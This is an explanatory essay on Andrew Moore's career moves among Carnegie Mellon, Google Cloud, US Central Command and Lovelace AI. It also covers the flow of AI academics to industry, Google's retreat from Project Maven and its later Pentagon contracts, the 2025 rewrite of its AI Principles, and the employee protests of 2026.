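It is harder to judge how much money influenced these moves. Between 2001 and 2021, annual earnings at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million for AI researchers in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 for those in universities, in 2015 dollars. AI researchers who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than similar ones who moved between universities, compared with 23% more for scientists in general. These figures don't prove that people moved for the money, because the same companies also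 had the computing power and data that AI research increasingly required. Still, the difference in pay was very large and growing, and Moore's evidence that it was only a secondary consideration was what departing colleagues had told him as their dean.

Akcigit and colleagues also compared the output of researchers who left for industry with that of researchers who changed universities. This is fairer than a comparison with researchers who stayed put, since those who changed universities were also willing to move. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year and obtaining 530% more patents. The patent increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because the chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

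Moore could cite the patents as a sign that ideas were reaching the market. But a patent lets its owner keep others from using the invention, while anyone can build on a published paper. These moves may well bring the public better products, as Moore said, but they also leave it with less open research.

### Whether universities hire enough

A report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, put much of the blame on universities. As Inside Higher Ed described it, student demand for computer science had soared, but universities had not created enough faculty posts to meet it. Growing numbers of new PhDs wanted academic careers, and universities that tried to hire AI faculty generally succeeded. Many had limited enrolment instead of expanding. At the University of Washington, more than 7,500 incoming students had applied for about 550 places in computer science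 and engineering.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Sternlicht reported that Johns Hopkins University planned to add over 100 professors in AI and data science and had received "hundreds" of applications. If candidates are available, a university can prevent much of the seed corn problem by spending more on posts.

This does not fully answer the critics. The think tank's researchers used demand for computer science as a stand-in for demand for AI, which is harder to measure. A new PhD may be able to teach a large class but not replace a senior specialist, and Gofman's work suggests that students notice the difference. Universities could probably solve the shortage of teachers by hiring more people, but the shortage of experienced ones would take much longer to fix.

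### Moore and Li as examples

Moore is an imperfect example of a researcher lost to industry. The studies measure the loss of people who teach, publish and supervise students, but Moore had spent four years running a school. Carnegie Mellon mainly lost an administrator, and it found a successor on its own faculty within a year. Google hired him to manage a business that sold AI to customers, so the argument over whether corporate laboratories publish enough hardly applies to him. His exit was still more complete than a leave of absence, because he gave up his professorship.

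Moore's earlier move to Google and back fits his theory quite well, and Li's return to Stanford fits it even better. Akcigit and colleagues list her leave as an example of the shift from universities to companies but do not mention her return. Her case shows that professors do move in both directions, as Moore described, but one famous professor's example is little evidence of how often this happens.

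### The argument in 2026

By 2026, some people who shared Moore's ideal were among those most worried about professors leaving for industry. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a cycle in which professors gain experience in industry and bring it back to their students. But he expected most colleagues on leave at AI laboratories to stay there, because it would be very hard to give up industry's resources and return to students with little equipment. The Information reported his remarks, and 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarised that reporting in Chinese. Professors who moved that year included Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both joined Meta.

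Moore did not mention computing power in his essay. In 2016 he could present the choice as one between exploring ideas at a university and putting them to use in a company. Gonzalez argues that much of the exploring now also needs a company's computers, which removes one of the main reasons to return to a university.

Companies also began recruiting outside computer science. Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economists from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia within a few months, according to *AI poaching*, a Washington Post article reprinted by Jewish World Review. In September 2026 Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, said she worried about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of her professors were to be away that year. Moore, who had lost four professors to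 Uber, had called the wider competition "great for our school".

These moves prompted an objection that hardly featured in 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warned that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Hiring more computer science lecturers would not help much, because the concern is losing experts who do not work for the companies they assess.

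Commentators disagreed on what universities should do about pay. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) opposed competing with technology companies for stars and favoured a system in which researchers can do well at every level. Moore's 2016 proposal would have given large grants to a few people with proven records. That might have kept some of the senior professors whose departures did the most harm in Gofman and Jin's study, but it would have done little for the junior researchers, who were the most likely to leave in the Census data.

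## What Moore and Google did afterwards

### Moore's products at Google Cloud

In 2018 Moore said he wanted to bring useful AI to companies outside the technology sector, and much of his later work fits that goal. VentureBeat reported that he was still making the same case at a conference in July 2019. "I'm quite frightened by how many potential problems there are in the world," he said, and he wanted more people to have the technology to deal with them. British zoologists, for example, had used AutoML to build a system that counted species in the wild.

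His group also built a tool for manufacturers that wanted cameras to spot faulty products on assembly lines. Well-run factories make few faulty products, so most customers had too few pictures of them to train a detector. Moore wondered whether Google could build one detector for everybody, and his team trained a system on millions of images of industrial products. It worked reasonably well even on products that weren't in the training images, and ten examples of the defects a customer cared about improved it. Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires 'Iced Tea' and 'Lemonaid'*, noted that Microsoft and at least half a dozen other suppliers offered something similar.

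By 2022 Moore also ran Vertex AI, a platform for building models, and products for call centres, document processing and retail. Some of these needed "little to no AI or ML expertise", according to MIT Technology Review's *Andrew Moore*. So he did produce the kind of tools he had promised. It is harder to say how widely companies outside the technology sector adopted them, because these accounts rely on his own examples and Google's product list.

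Moore also told Kahn about projects that Google Cloud had turned down or hesitated over. Two committees of engineers, managers and social scientists reviewed its AI work. "Iced Tea" looked at general tools for many customers, and "Lemonaid" at systems built for one. Google declined to build software that would use a caller's breathing and tone of voice to judge stress, because it risked racial or ethnic bias. It was also wary of software to check that factory workers wore safety equipment, since a repressive government might adapt it to track dissidents. The Maven protesters had similarly worried that a customer would put harmless-looking image recognition to a harmful use.

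### His work with the armed forces while at Google

On 27 August 2019 Moore spoke at the Air Force's Information Technology & Cyberpower Conference at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama (Birchfield, 2019). He also became a commissioner of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study how the Pentagon could use AI. Eric Schmidt chaired it. Its vice chairman was Robert Work, who had co-chaired the CNAS task force with Moore, according to Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon*.

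The commission recommended policy, and Moore could have served on it in a private capacity. His Senate testimony is better evidence that military work was part of his job. In *Statement of Dr. Andrew Moore*, Moore (2022) said he had "spent time as an advisor" to the Defense Department as a member of Google Cloud's leadership team. He did not say when, or what he advised on.

He gave that testimony on 3 May 2022 to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. His first recommendation was that the Pentagon use AI to defend its networks by checking for known attacks on a very large scale, flagging unusual activity that might be a new attack, and identifying insider threats.

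Second, he wanted the department to combine data it kept in separate systems. He asked the senators to imagine one database that tracked shipping containers, another that listed their contents, and a third that held analyses of the materials in each product. Together, they might show that goods containing a particular alloy were all going to the same country through different ports.

His third recommendation was close to what he had been telling businesses. He said that people who could not program should be able to use AI tools, and that teams should be able to build or adapt a system in hours or days, for instance to find a ship lost at sea. In his spoken remarks he asked senators to support the Pentagon's new central AI office and worried that they would offer "just lots of talk". He also warned that "you cannot just magic AI on top of existing systems", almost what he had told companies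 in 2018.

Moore was an expert witness who also had a commercial interest. In his statement, he promoted Vertex AI by name and urged the committee to encourage "modern, cloud-based technologies". His favourite example of Google's military work was a Navy project in which drones photographed ships and Google's software checked the images for rust, saving thousands of hours a year. Rust detection was well within the AI Principles. He did not mention the principles or Maven in the statement.

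### Central Command and Lovelace AI

Moore left Google in January 2023 to look for missions where he could have a big impact, he told Defense One (*CENTCOM Hires AI Guru from Google*, 2023). On 19 April, US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East and nearby regions, announced that he would be its first adviser on AI, robotics, cloud computing and data analytics. He had approached the command himself. The command was looking for technical talent but had not advertised such a post, its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Breaking Defense (*CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor*, 2023).

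CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023) quotes Moore on why he joined the command. He said he loved the mathematics but wanted to see theory applied "where it really makes a positive difference", and he found the command's mission "seriously inspiring". He had given much the same reason for joining Google in 2018, though he spoke then of helping businesses rather than soldiers.

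The Defense One interview also contains Moore's only known comment on Project Maven. He said he had done some work on Maven and called its approach "a dramatic step forward" towards putting "the power in the hands of people close to the actual mission". He wanted operators to be able to fix their own software within hours rather than wait three months for a supplier, because an enemy would quickly find countermeasures.

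The article does not date his work on Maven. Moore began advising Google in September 2018 and the contract ran until March 2019, so he could have worked on its last months. He could equally have done the work later, as an adviser to the Pentagon. His praise for the programme's approach does not show whether he thought Google had been wrong to leave.

Andrew Moore's view that people should make the decisions seems to have changed little. Fox News reported in 2023 that he and Schuyler Moore saw AI as a way to digest data for commanders, who would still decide. He had said the same when CNAS launched its task force.

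By the time Central Command hired him, Moore had also founded a company, Lovelace AI, which Breaking Defense mentioned but the command's own announcement did not. The fullest account of the company is Wikipedia's *Draft:Andrew Moore (Computer scientist)*, which should be read with some caution because a contributor who disclosed being paid by an employer worked on it and a reviewer declined it in February 2026. The draft lists Moore as co-founder and chief executive, dates the company to January 2023, places it in Pittsburgh, and reports a funding round of about $16 million in 2025.

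According to the draft, Lovelace AI combines satellite images, sensor readings and written reports to help people make urgent decisions, and its intended users include military commanders. If so, Moore was advising a military command while running a company that sought military customers. Holding both roles is common among Pentagon advisers and may have been properly managed, but neither Central Command's announcement nor the two trade reports explain how it was managed. It is also unclear how long he kept the advisory post.

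Moore does not seem to have said more about why he left Carnegie Mellon. He had returned to the university after his first spell at Google, but in 2023 he went to a startup and the military instead.

### Google's military work from 2019 to 2021

Google finished the Maven contract in March 2019, as Greene had promised. Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that the company taking over would run some of the work on Google's "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI". This kept Moore's products out of Maven, but it was less of a break than the protesters had wanted because Google would still supply computing power to the programme. Walker added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company.

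Walker spoke more openly that November, at a conference held by the commission on which Moore served. He said that the decision to leave Maven concerned "a discrete contract, not a broader statement" about Google's willingness to work with the Defense Department. Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* quoted him as saying that Google was "eager to do more". It was already working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, healthcare and detecting faked video, and was seeking the certifications it needed to handle classified data. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* reported that he still ruled out weapons.

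Walker's account is consistent with Google's published promise in 2018 to keep working with the armed forces and look for more such work, but it leaves out the pressure from staff. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven, shared the stage with Walker and said that some Google engineers on the project had felt "a little bit ostracized" by colleagues. Shanahan was pleased with the products Google had delivered and blamed the trouble partly on the company's reluctance to discuss its role in public.

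In November 2021 Thomas Kurian, who had replaced Greene as head of Google Cloud, announced that Google would "absolutely bid" for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the large Pentagon cloud contract that succeeded JEDI, if the department invited it. Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud contract* (2021) reported his explanation of what had changed. Google had lacked the security clearances for JEDI, and some of the work would have conflicted with the AI Principles. JEDI would also have gone to a single supplier, whereas the new contract would have several, so Google could decline individual jobs.

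Kurian acknowledged that "not every Googler will agree". Fox Business' *Google to pursue Pentagon cloud-computing contract* called the bid a test of whether Sundar Pichai had tamed an outspoken workforce. The Pentagon gave Google a share of the contract in December 2022, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

### The 2025 revision of the AI Principles

Google dropped its ban on weapons work on 4 February 2025, two years after Moore left. Its 2018 text is still online, with a note of that date directing readers to the newer version, *Our AI Principles*. The newer version has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and no list of uses that the company will not pursue.

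Google has dropped the exclusions for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, and has weakened the other two. In 2018 it ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but it now says it develops applications whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights, but now promises oversight and "due diligence" to keep its work in line with them.

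Manyika and Hassabis (2025) presented the new version to the public in *Responsible AI*. James Manyika was Google's senior vice president for research, and Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. They cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments with shared values should create AI that "supports national security".

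Bicheno (2025), in *If you don't like Google's AI principles well it has others*, observed that their post did not mention that the exclusions had been removed. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, established the removal by comparing the page with earlier screenshots. Someone who read only the post would have learned that Google had reorganised its principles, but could easily have missed that it no longer ruled out weapons.

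### The Pentagon agreements and the staff response

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026), the companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Google's maximum is more than thirteen times the $15 million it had expected from its original Maven work, though it may earn less.

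Google went further in April 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under the agreement, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He read OpenAI's contract as giving firmer guarantees on surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of its text.

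Google might have been able to defend this deal under the 2018 exclusions, since injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general model like Gemini. But in 2018 it also said it was "not developing AI for use in weapons", which is hard to reconcile with a promise to adjust the model's safeguards for a military customer.

On 27 April, while the two sides were still negotiating, hundreds of employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). About 600 people had signed by the time news of the likely deal leaked, and around a thousand had by early May. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported. They argued that refusing all classified work was the "only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated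 with harmful uses.

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. On 1 May the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, listed Google among eight companies whose AI it would deploy on classified networks.

The protest continued on 5 May, when DeepMind employees in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions. They wanted it to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Theirs would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

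Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned over the contracts in June. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, also resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that such technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC reported a wider backlash that month and spoke to several tech workers, some of whom had recently resigned from DeepMind.

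In 2018 about 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations had been enough to end a contract. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that staff now had less influence because cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened their bargaining position and made it harder to organise. She said Google had also shut down, after Maven, many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that employees used to organise. The smaller number of signatures may also be because fewer staff knew what was happening, since a DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the deal.

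Competition made it easier for Google to resist pressure to refuse the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing them. Google could therefore argue that refusing would harm the company and would not keep AI out of classified systems.

### Whether the critics of 2018 were right

The former employee who told Business Insider in 2018 that staff wanted less alignment with the military was right to worry, because Google's military ties grew closer and by 2026 went well beyond Maven. Some of this was predictable in 2018, since Google had openly said it would look for more military work, but the end of the weapons exclusion was harder to foresee.

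There is no evidence that Moore caused any of these decisions. Walker spoke for Google on the end of Maven and the company's wider Pentagon work, Kurian announced the cloud bid, and Manyika and Hassabis explained the new principles. It is unclear which executive approved the 2026 agreement, but Moore had left more than three years earlier. Several competitors that had never hired him accepted similar terms, which suggests that pressure from the Pentagon and from rivals was enough to lead Google to the agreement.

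Moore did take part in the earlier, less controversial stage. He advised the Defense Department as a Google Cloud leader, spoke at an Air Force conference and praised the company's Navy work to senators. This may have helped restore Google's standing with the military after Maven. Without internal records like the leaked Maven emails, it is hard to judge how much it mattered.
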